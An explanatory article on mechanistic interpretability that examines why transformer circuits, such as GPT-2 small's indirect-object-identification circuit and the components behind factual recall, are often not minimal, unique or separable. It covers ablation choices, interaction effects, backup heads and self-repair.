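# Causal Entanglement in Neural Networks: Why Circuits Are Often Not Minimal, Unique or Separable

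## What a circuit is and how it is tested

A neural network computes its output using millions or billions of numbers called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to recover this procedure by examining the network's inner parts and intervening on them. Much of this research involves looking for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose as the part that produces one particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence.

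The term "circuit" comes from research on image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defined a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network" and described examples such as one that builds a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows. Research on language models then defined circuits by the tasks they perform. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call a circuit a subgraph "responsible for some behavior".

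Since 2022, experimenters have found many circuits that they could shrink, replace with a very different part of the same network, or delete with little effect because other components compensated. In these cases, parts of the network share, duplicate or offset one another's causal roles, and the behaviour does not divide into independent pieces. "Causal entanglement" is a convenient label for these phenomena, not an established technical term.

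### Components, the residual stream and edges

The language models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a long list of numbers, and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and MLP blocks (small conventional neural networks) process each position separately.

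Circuit researchers mostly use the description of this machinery in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back into it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token's representation and everything earlier components have written. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

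Since the stream is a sum, each component's input includes a contribution from every earlier component. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model and the usual test subject in this field, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in it. They treat a head's three inputs separately. The query and key determine where the head looks, and the value determines what it copies. Of these edges, 31,320 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. Merging the three inputs reduces the total to 11,611, while splitting the graph by token position or by neuron increases it greatly, so the set of possible circuits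 depends on how a researcher draws the graph.

Proposed circuits usually make up a tiny share of the model's computational graph. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, a program that starts at the output, works backwards and deletes each edge whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. For sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model must continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small.

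### Removing a part and measuring the damage

The most studied task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually score the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Here that is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 such sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

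Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probability for two reasons. First, a component that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. Second, the logit difference is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a component that adds two units to the difference does so whatever its starting value. Adding two units to an answer's logit, by contrast, might raise the answer's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting point. However, a change that simply damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

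To learn whether a component matters for the score, researchers ablate it, meaning that they overwrite its output with something uninformative and run the rest of the model as usual. There are three common choices of replacement:

- Zero ablation puts in zeros. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, however, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average over a reference set of prompts. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar and removes the information about which name occurs twice.
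- Resample ablation puts in the value that the component takes on one other prompt, for instance the same sentence with different names.

The choice of ablation method can decide what belongs in the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct answer was known. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information and makes the edge look essential, while resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy and makes the edge look useless. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task.

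The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little practical difference. For circuits made of whole components, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97, in one setting, between the accuracy that models lose under the two methods. Circuits whose removal lowers accuracy more under one method also tend to lower it more under the other, even if the amounts differ.

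Resampling can also run in two directions. In noising, researchers run the model on the clean prompt and insert activations (internal values) from a corrupted one to find which parts the behaviour needs. In denoising, they run the corrupted prompt and insert clean activations to find which parts are enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the two methods give different results. If an output requires both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the output, but noising A alone does not break it because B is still clean. Using only noising therefore misses parts that have a duplicate.

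### Faithfulness and completeness

Testing a whole circuit means ablating everything outside it. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone then reproduces the full model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues do this edge by edge: a component inside the circuit receives current values along the circuit's edges and corrupted values along all others. They put the result on a common scale,

(m − b′) / (b − b′),

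where m is the circuit's score, b the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ its score on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 that it does no better than a model fed corrupted input.

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification (IOI). When they mean-ablated the other nodes, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the specified token positions, which matches how Wang and colleagues had described the circuit, and found a median faithfulness well above 100%. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely around the average. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

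Even a perfect score can leave out half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical pathways side by side, either of which is enough for the right answer. One pathway alone is completely faithful, yet deleting it from the model changes nothing. Their remedy is a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit to contain everything that can support the behaviour, so that removing it destroys the behaviour. In formal terms, let F be the average logit difference, M the model and C the circuit. For every subset K of the circuit,

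|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Choosing the found pathway as K exposes the problem, since the circuit is then empty and the model still works. Twenty-six heads already have about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only sample them.

### Interaction

Completeness is hard to test because the effect of removing several parts need not follow from the effects of removing each. Let Δ stand for the effect of a removal, counted as the drop in logit difference or in whatever score is in use. The interaction between parts A and B is

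I(A,B) = Δ(A,B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B),

the joint effect minus the two single effects. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3 that falls to 0 when both parts are gone:

| How A and B are connected | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Δ(A,B) | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own share | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B needs A's output (a chain) | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Either one is enough (a spare) | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |

All of these occur in real models. In the IOI circuit, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found negative interactions for all 36 pairs of one head that detects the repeated name and one later head that uses this information, as expected in a chain. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports an extreme positive interaction in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. Removing one of two rows of weights raised the model's error by 0.02 and removing the other raised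 it by 0.006, but removing both raised it by about 2.04. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found roughly additive effects for a random set of eleven heads. In the same paper, removing eleven IOI heads together, some of them backup heads that matter mainly once others are gone, reduced the logit difference by 1.30, while their individual effects summed to 0.67.

The formula also explains why noising and denoising give different results. Let A be one component and B everything on the paths that bypass it. Noising A measures Δ(A). Denoising A in a corrupted run measures what A adds when B is already corrupted, which is Δ(A,B) − Δ(B). The denoising effect minus the noising effect is therefore I(A,B). Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove this relation (they write the interaction with the opposite sign) and find a large gap for one head in the IOI circuit, whose effect is 2.58 by denoising and 0.29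 by noising.

The same experiments showed that the whole IOI circuit interacts with the rest of the model. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and removing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, but removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Together, the heads outside the circuit therefore raise the logit difference when the circuit is present and shift the output towards the wrong name when it is removed.

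### What people expect of a circuit

Researchers often expect a circuit to be minimal, unique and separable. A circuit is minimal if removing any part of it damages the behaviour, though definitions vary in strength, and the strongest requires that no smaller circuit exists. It is unique if no other subgraph of the same model passes the same tests for the same behaviour. It is separable if the effect of removing any group of parts equals the sum of the effects of removing each part alone, which means that every interaction is zero.

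Few researchers have defended all of this outright, but definitions of a circuit include the expectation of minimality. Hanna and colleagues write that recent work generally understands a task's circuit as the "minimal" faithful subgraph, and Conmy and colleagues describe the standard procedure as "removing as many unnecessary components and connections from the model as possible". Heimersheim and Nanda are more careful, noting that circuit studies typically do not claim to have found the smallest set of components.

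The assumption that circuits are unique came largely from how researchers worded their claims. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that researchers write of "the IOI circuit" or "the induction circuit", which assumes one stable circuit per task. Conmy and colleagues likewise asked whether a search method finds "the subgraph" behind the model's algorithm, although in one of their experiments the order in which ACDC visited the edges affected the result.

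Separability has the strongest basis in earlier work. Olah and colleagues hoped that "statements about model behavior could be broken down into statements about circuits". Elhage and colleagues showed that attention heads in the same layer work independently and add their outputs together. This independence does not extend to the effects of removing heads, because later components respond non-linearly to the summed outputs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and its bypass is zero when everything downstream is linear up to a constant. They also prove that otherwise it is bounded by how much the component and its bypass change between the two inputs and by how sharply the downstream function curves. They found no interaction in 99 of 129 compiled toy transformers, so a method that does well on such benchmarks may still fail on a trained model.

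These expectations matter to anyone who wants to use a circuit. An auditor who finds one circuit harmless has learned little if a second, unexamined circuit can produce the same behaviour. An editor who disables a circuit to remove a behaviour needs to know that no other part of the network will produce it. For Olah and colleagues, the test of understanding a circuit is whether one can predict the effect of changing its weights. Circuits do allow some predictions. Wang and colleagues used theirs to predict that repeating the other name as well would confuse GPT-2 small. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

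Predicting the effect of intervening on many parts at once is harder, and the number of measurements needed depends on separability. If effects add, 144 measurements are enough to predict the effect of removing any set of heads in GPT-2 small. If heads interact only in pairs, another 10,296 are needed. If larger groups interact as well, there are about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of heads to consider, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that exact methods are infeasible for the models people care about.

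## Name-finding in GPT-2 small: heads that take over when others are removed

GPT-2 small has too many sets of heads to test them all, but Wang and colleagues removed several whole groups while working out the IOI circuit. When they removed the three heads that write the correct name into the output, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads made up for most of the loss.

### How the circuit picks a name

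The correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this from 15 sentence templates, with random names, places and objects and the two opening names in either order. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave it an average probability of 49%. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues propose that 26 heads in seven classes carry out this procedure. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

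| Class | Heads | Acts at | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attends to the first "John" and signals a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | records that the word before was "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | attends to "went" and also signals a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
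| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | attends to a name and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | "to" | contributes mainly when the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching. They replaced one head's output with its value on a prompt containing three unrelated names, and let the change spread only along paths that pass through no other attention head. When these paths end at the output, the resulting change in the logit difference is the head's direct effect. Its total effect also includes effects that pass through later heads.

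The duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and attend to the first. Induction heads detect the same repetition less directly, using previous-token heads, which record at each word what the preceding word was. An induction head normally continues repeated patterns, so after "A B … A" it attends to B and raises B's logit. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", and later heads use their output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared.

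Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with their outputs on altered sentences. Interfering with the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference. Changing the position information produced at least 88% of that drop, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8%.

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here John) pass this information on. From the final word "to", they place about half their attention on the second "John", and their output alters the queries of the name movers, which determine where those heads look. Without this signal, the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The signal has two parts, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the name. By inverting each part separately, Wang and colleagues arrived at an approximate formula:

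logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T.

P is 1 when the position information is correct and −1 when it is inverted. T is 1 when the name is correct, 0 when it is a random name and −1 when the two names are swapped. The formula's average error was 7% of the normal logit difference, so the two signals have nearly separable effects. Inverting both signals gave a logit difference of −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary".

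The name movers then attend to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59, and copy it. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers do the opposite, and pass the same test 98% of the time when the sign of their output is reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong.

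These experiments all left the MLPs in place, but the MLPs' roles overlap in a similar way. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, yet removing all eleven at once reduced the logit difference to −1.1.

### Testing the circuit

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a 13-head circuit that leaves out all the backup and negative heads and three others from the 26-head circuit. The smaller circuit was more faithful, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger one fell short by 0.46. Choosing by faithfulness alone would therefore have meant choosing the circuit with no backup heads.

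The 13-head circuit did worse on completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. When random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, the model kept a much higher logit difference than the small circuit did. The 26-head circuit passed these checks but failed when Wang and colleagues built sets of heads to remove, adding one head at a time to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One set combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and they could not explain why such mixtures exposed a gap.

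Their minimality test is less demanding than its name suggests. For each head v in the circuit C, they looked for some set K of other heads that makes

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

noticeably large, where F is the average logit difference. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the model's 3.56. However, K can be any set that makes the head look useful. Backup head 9.0 passed only after the removal of all the name movers and negative heads, when deleting it lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The test also ignores the direction of the change. With name movers 9.9 and 10.0 already gone, deleting 9.6 raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counted as evidence that 9.6 belongs. The results show that each head has some effect in some damaged version of the circuit, which leaves open whether a smaller circuit would do as well.

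### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together to check for heads with the same function that they had missed. The model still worked, so they repeated path patching with the name movers removed and looked for heads that now had a large direct effect. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and exceeded a 2% threshold, which they describe as arbitrary.

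Four of these eight backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Two others (10.2 and 11.9) attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mostly promotes the wrong answer, while 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively.

A head's resemblance to a name mover also poorly predicts whether it compensates when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used resample ablation to measure each head's total effect with and without the name movers. Three of the four heads that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect in both cases. The effect of 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 went from hurting task performance (−0.36) to improving it (+0.24). The effects of 10.6 and 11.9 grew by 0.10 and 0.07.

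Part of the recovery comes from heads outside the backup class. Negative name mover 10.7 normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it raises the difference by 0.27 once the name movers are gone. Erramilli (2026) measured this dependence in *Mechanistic Tomography* by removing whole groups of heads, averaging over four sentence frames with the names in both orders. Under mean ablation, removing the two negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.27, and removing the three name movers lowered it by 0.30. Removing both groups raised it by 0.14, compared with the 1.97 expected if the effects were separable. The negative heads suppress names that earlier heads have begun to copy, so they have much less to suppress when the name movers are missing. The interaction between these two groups, 1.83, is larger than the one between the name movers and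 the backups, about 1.08.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a similar pattern in the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference. In the intact model, the name movers add 2.52, the eight backups add 0.57 and the other 133 heads subtract 0.77. Removing the name movers raises the backups' contribution to 1.68 and the other heads' to 0.39. The backups gain 1.11 and the other heads gain 1.16, so the documented backups supply only about half of the compensation.

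Wang and colleagues suggested that this compensation might come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so could reward a model for working with parts missing. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identify rescaling by the model's normalisation layers as one contributor. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose another explanation, that some heads already oppose the name movers in the intact model.

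The 5% figure depends on the method. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for interpretability experiments, includes a replication in which it rose slightly, from 3.48 to 3.52.

| Source | Replacement for the name movers' output | Prompts | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | average over prompts with three unrelated names | 15 templates, both name orders | about −0.18 |
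| *MURANO* | average | IOI prompts | +0.04 |
| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | zeros | one template | −0.28 |
| Erramilli | average over the same template | four frames, both name orders | −0.30 |
| Erramilli | zeros | four frames, both name orders | about +0.1 |

The difference between 5% and 11% comes partly from different starting values. The prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation* produce a lower initial logit difference, and the same loss of 0.28 would be 8% of Wang and colleagues' starting value of 3.56. The remaining gap, about 0.1 in logit difference, could come from either the ablation method or the prompts. Erramilli's figures imply that switching from averages to zeros on the same prompts changes the result by about 0.4. With averages, the loss was 0.46 on one template and 0.30 across all eight conditions. No experiment has varied each choice separately between the two original set-ups,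 so the exact contribution of each is unknown. All of these changes are small next to the 2.52 that the name movers contribute directly.

### Comparing a head's effect before and after a removal

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they happened to remove the right group of heads and then looked again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this into a general method, CoAx. A researcher supplies a set S of primary heads, here the three name movers. For every other head u, CoAx compares the effect of removing u from the intact model with the effect of removing it after S has gone:

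δ(u) = z(intact) − z(u removed)

δ(u | S) = z(S removed) − z(S and u removed).

Here z is the full list of logits, one for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. To turn a list of logit changes v into a single size, the method uses

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²,

where pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives token i and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting more. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and E is then zero. The CoAx score is the growth in size:

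score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u)).

A positive score means the head matters more once S is missing. A head that is equally important in both situations scores zero. The calculation does not require the right answer to the prompt. For the 141 candidate heads, it takes 284 evaluations on the prompts, including one of the intact model.

The case for removing S first rests on a proof that measurements of the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head. Consider a model whose logits are

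z = base + [q + (1 − q) b] w,

where w is a pattern of logits favouring the right answer. The value q is 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone. The backup head's activation b is normally 1 and becomes 0 when the head is ablated. Another head, n, is also active at 1 but does not appear in the formula at all.

While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup changes nothing, and the gradient of the output with respect to b, (1 − q)w, is zero. The same holds for n. Any score computed only from a head's own activation, gradient and individual ablation effect must therefore be the same for both heads. Removing the primary heads sets q to 0, and the bracket then equals b. The output is unchanged because b is 1, but ablating the backup as well removes w entirely, while ablating n still does nothing. CoAx gives the backup a positive score, E(w), and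 gives n zero.

The proof applies when the backup heads are perfectly dormant and each score is computed from one head at a time. The real backups already contribute 0.57 in the intact model, and comparing heads can also reveal them without removing any. Ranking the intact model's heads by how closely their output strength follows that of the name movers finds the backups almost as well as CoAx does.

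The change in a head's effect when other heads are removed can be broken down into interactions. These can be defined for groups larger than pairs. For a group T, the interaction I(T) is the joint effect of removing T minus the individual effects of its heads and the interactions of all smaller groups within T. The effect of removing any set of heads is then the sum of its heads' individual effects and the interactions of all groups within the set.

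The conditional effect δ(u | S) equals the effect of removing S and u together minus the effect of removing S alone. When both are written as sums, every term without u appears twice and cancels. Subtracting u's own individual effect leaves

δ(u | S) − δ(u) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), over every non-empty group R within S.

With three name movers, there are seven interaction terms for each candidate backup head: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. CoAx measures their sum without computing them separately, so terms with opposite signs can cancel, and the sum does not show which name mover a backup covers for. In the IOI circuit, a version of the score that uses only pairs ranks the backups nearly as well, but larger groups still matter for predicting the size of an effect. Erramilli found a three-way interaction of 0.32 among name movers, backups and negative heads under mean ablation, and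 0.60 under zero ablation.

### How well the score finds the backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* evaluates its rankings by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CoAx scored 0.941 in recovering the eight documented backups. The best standard method applied to the intact model, which was gradient-based, scored 0.665, and ablating heads one at a time scored 0.603. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so much of the improvement comes from subtracting each head's importance in the intact model. The same subtraction raised the gradient-based method's score to 0.938.

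CoAx's ranking has an AUC of 0.941 but still contains errors near the top. Its eight highest-ranked heads include four of the eight documented backups, and its top twenty include six.

This test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, which is the first step of CoAx. *Conditional Co-Ablation* addresses this with a second reference set, chosen using only the intact model, of heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. Three of the five are documented backups. CoAx scored 0.983 on this set, against 0.444 for single ablation.

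The ranking also depends on which heads are removed. The researchers searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to task performance, overall change to the output and depth in the network. Using these groups as S gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

To check that the backup heads support the behaviour, the researchers removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so they could not compensate for the loss. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing CoAx's top eight heads instead lowered it by 0.90, and freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27, though the random result varied widely.

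Removing both groups together gives the clearest sign that they overlap in function. Removing the three name movers lowered performance by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. Erramilli found the same pattern with mean ablation on one template, where the drops were 0.46 and 0.35 separately and 1.87 together. With all eleven heads removed, the model in *Conditional Co-Ablation* still preferred the right name 71% of the time, so other components can also support the behaviour.

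The last test checks whether adding heads chosen by CoAx makes an incomplete circuit more complete. Here incompleteness is the difference between how much the full model and the circuit each lose when the name movers are removed. This is narrower than the test by Wang and colleagues, in which any set of heads can be removed. A circuit without the backups had an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding CoAx's top eight heads reduced this to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50.

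The documented circuit, with all eight known backups, scored 0.30, slightly worse than the version CoAx completed. Adding the heads that had the largest effects after the name movers were removed gave the lowest score, 0.18, although only one of those heads is a documented backup. Several sets of heads can therefore close this gap, so a low score does not show that a researcher has found the heads that normally compensate.

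Beyond this circuit, the evidence is weaker. CoAx scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the main induction heads along with the heads that CoAx selected did more damage than removing them along with random heads. In five of the eight, removing CoAx's choices also did more damage than removing the next-strongest induction heads.

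CoAx also requires researchers to already know which heads to remove first. In the IOI circuit, removing one name mover was enough to find the backups with an AUC of 0.94, but removing four unrelated heads along with the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.74.

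## Recalling a fact: partial contributions and layers that make up for deleted ones

A model completing an IOI sentence copies the name from the prompt. A recalled fact has to come from the model's weights instead, and more parts of the network contribute to it. Given "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", a model retrieves "Italy" in two stages. Early MLP layers first add many facts about the Colosseum to the residual stream at the last token of its name, which comes before the words that specify which fact is needed. Later components then bring out the right one.

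### Weak signals that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied the second stage, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as a person's sport or a landmark's country. For each component, they calculated what it writes directly into the logits at the final token. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could also split each head's contribution into a part from the subject ("The Colosseum") and a part from the relation ("is in the country of"). They found four sources of support for the right answer:

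- Subject heads read from the subject and promote things associated with it, whatever the prompt asks.
- Relation heads read from the relation and promote many possible answers, here many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLPs at the final token also promote many possible answers and do not favour the right one.

Chughtai and colleagues classed a head as a subject or relation head only if its contribution from one source was more than ten times its contribution from the other, a cutoff they call somewhat arbitrary.

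Subject heads sometimes promote irrelevant words. One head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan promotes "fight" for the Colosseum. The model's final ranking for the Colosseum prompt also shows traces of both kinds of signal. Italy comes first, followed by Albania, a country unrelated to the Colosseum, and Rome, which is not a country.

The following numbers are illustrative, chosen to reproduce that ranking. Each entry is what one source adds to a word's logit.

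| Source | Italy | Albania | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| MLPs | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Sum | 7.0 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

On their own, the subject heads would produce "Rome", while the relation heads and the MLPs would each produce "Albania". The mixed heads would produce the correct answer, "Italy", but with odds of only about 2 to 1 over "Rome". The sum of all the contributions favours "Italy" over "Albania" by 2.5 logits, or odds of about 12 to 1, because "Italy" is the only word that every source promotes strongly.

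This kind of addition can look like redundancy. In the table, Italy stays ahead by 5.0 to 4.5 when the subject heads are removed and by 5.0 to 3.7 when the mixed heads are removed, but removing both puts Albania ahead by 3.7 to 3.0. If the score is whether the model answers correctly, removing either group alone has no effect and removing both makes the model fail, as expected of a component and its spare. If the score is the logit difference between Italy and Albania, the removals lower it by 2.0 and 1.2 separately and by 3.2 together, so the interaction is zero.

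*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports this pattern in models that process both images and text, when the image conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the learned answer. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 changed the prediction, removing any one of them alone did not. Single removals still lowered the answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. In PaliGemma 3B, the share of predictions that withstood every single-head removal was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

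A logit difference between two countries also misses most of the effect of the relation heads and MLPs, which raise both logits. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the IOI circuit, because comparing "Mary" with "John" shows how the model selects between names but not how it predicts that a name comes next.

They therefore also measured the loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. For the country prompts, cutting the relation heads' direct path to the output raised the loss by 710%. Cutting the direct paths from the mixed heads, subject heads and MLPs raised it by 375%, 250% and 207% respectively. These effects vary with the question. Cutting the subject heads' path raised the loss by only 17% for the sports prompts, and cutting the relation heads' path raised it by only 11% for questions about a food's main nutrient.

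Across the whole dataset, the MLPs supplied 30% of the right answer's logit, the mixed heads 27%, the relation heads 24% and the subject heads 18%. These shares leave out several components that push against the answer. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour.

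Oskin counted single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads as units. When the total to be explained included opposing contributions, one prediction appeared to rest on between 3,000 and 200,000 units. Measured against the net contribution, it rested on dozens. In a twelve-layer model, eight units were enough to produce the prediction when Oskin set every other unit at that token position to zero, but thirteen had to be removed from the otherwise intact model before the prediction changed. Whether a prediction seems to be spread over many parts therefore depends partly on how one counts.

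Subject and relation are also less separate in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b. Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head there that promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, although it attended only to the relation. When they stopped the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player. Earlier heads had evidently copied information about the player into the relation tokens.

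Some factual tasks depend on far fewer parts. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. In each model, replacing the values of one or two MLP neurons with their values on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin by which the model preferred the right verdict.

### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla 7B

Chughtai and colleagues cut only direct paths to the output because McGrath and colleagues had found in 2023 that later layers make up for deleted ones in factual recall too.

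McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts to study Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model that DeepMind trained without dropout. They measured the importance of each attention and MLP layer for the model's top-ranked next token in two ways:

- The direct effect is what the layer itself writes towards that token's logit. They converted the layer's output straight into logits, keeping the model's final rescaling step fixed.
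- The total effect is how far the logit falls when they resample-ablate the layer and every later layer recalculates. They used replacements from 15 other prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since deleting a layer also deprives later layers of information. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the last layers, so ranking the layers by one would give a very different order from ranking them by the other.

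The logits are a sum of what all the layers write, so the difference between the two measures must come from changes in later layers. With the rescaling step held fixed,

drop in logit = D − C,

where D is the deleted layer's direct effect and C is the total increase in the direct effects of all later layers. McGrath and colleagues found two sources of C. In one example, deleting attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The second source was the late MLP layers. These normally lower the logit of the leading token, and they lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the token is missing.

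Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the answer's logit. In one network, a later layer adds nothing until the earlier layer is deleted, and then adds 1.4. In another, a later layer always subtracts 70% of what the earlier layer adds, so it subtracts 1.4 before the deletion and nothing afterwards. In both networks the logit falls by only 0.6, because the change in the later layer's output offsets 70% of the 2.0 lost. But only the first network has a substitute for the deleted layer, since in the second the layer's net contribution was already 0.6 before the deletion.

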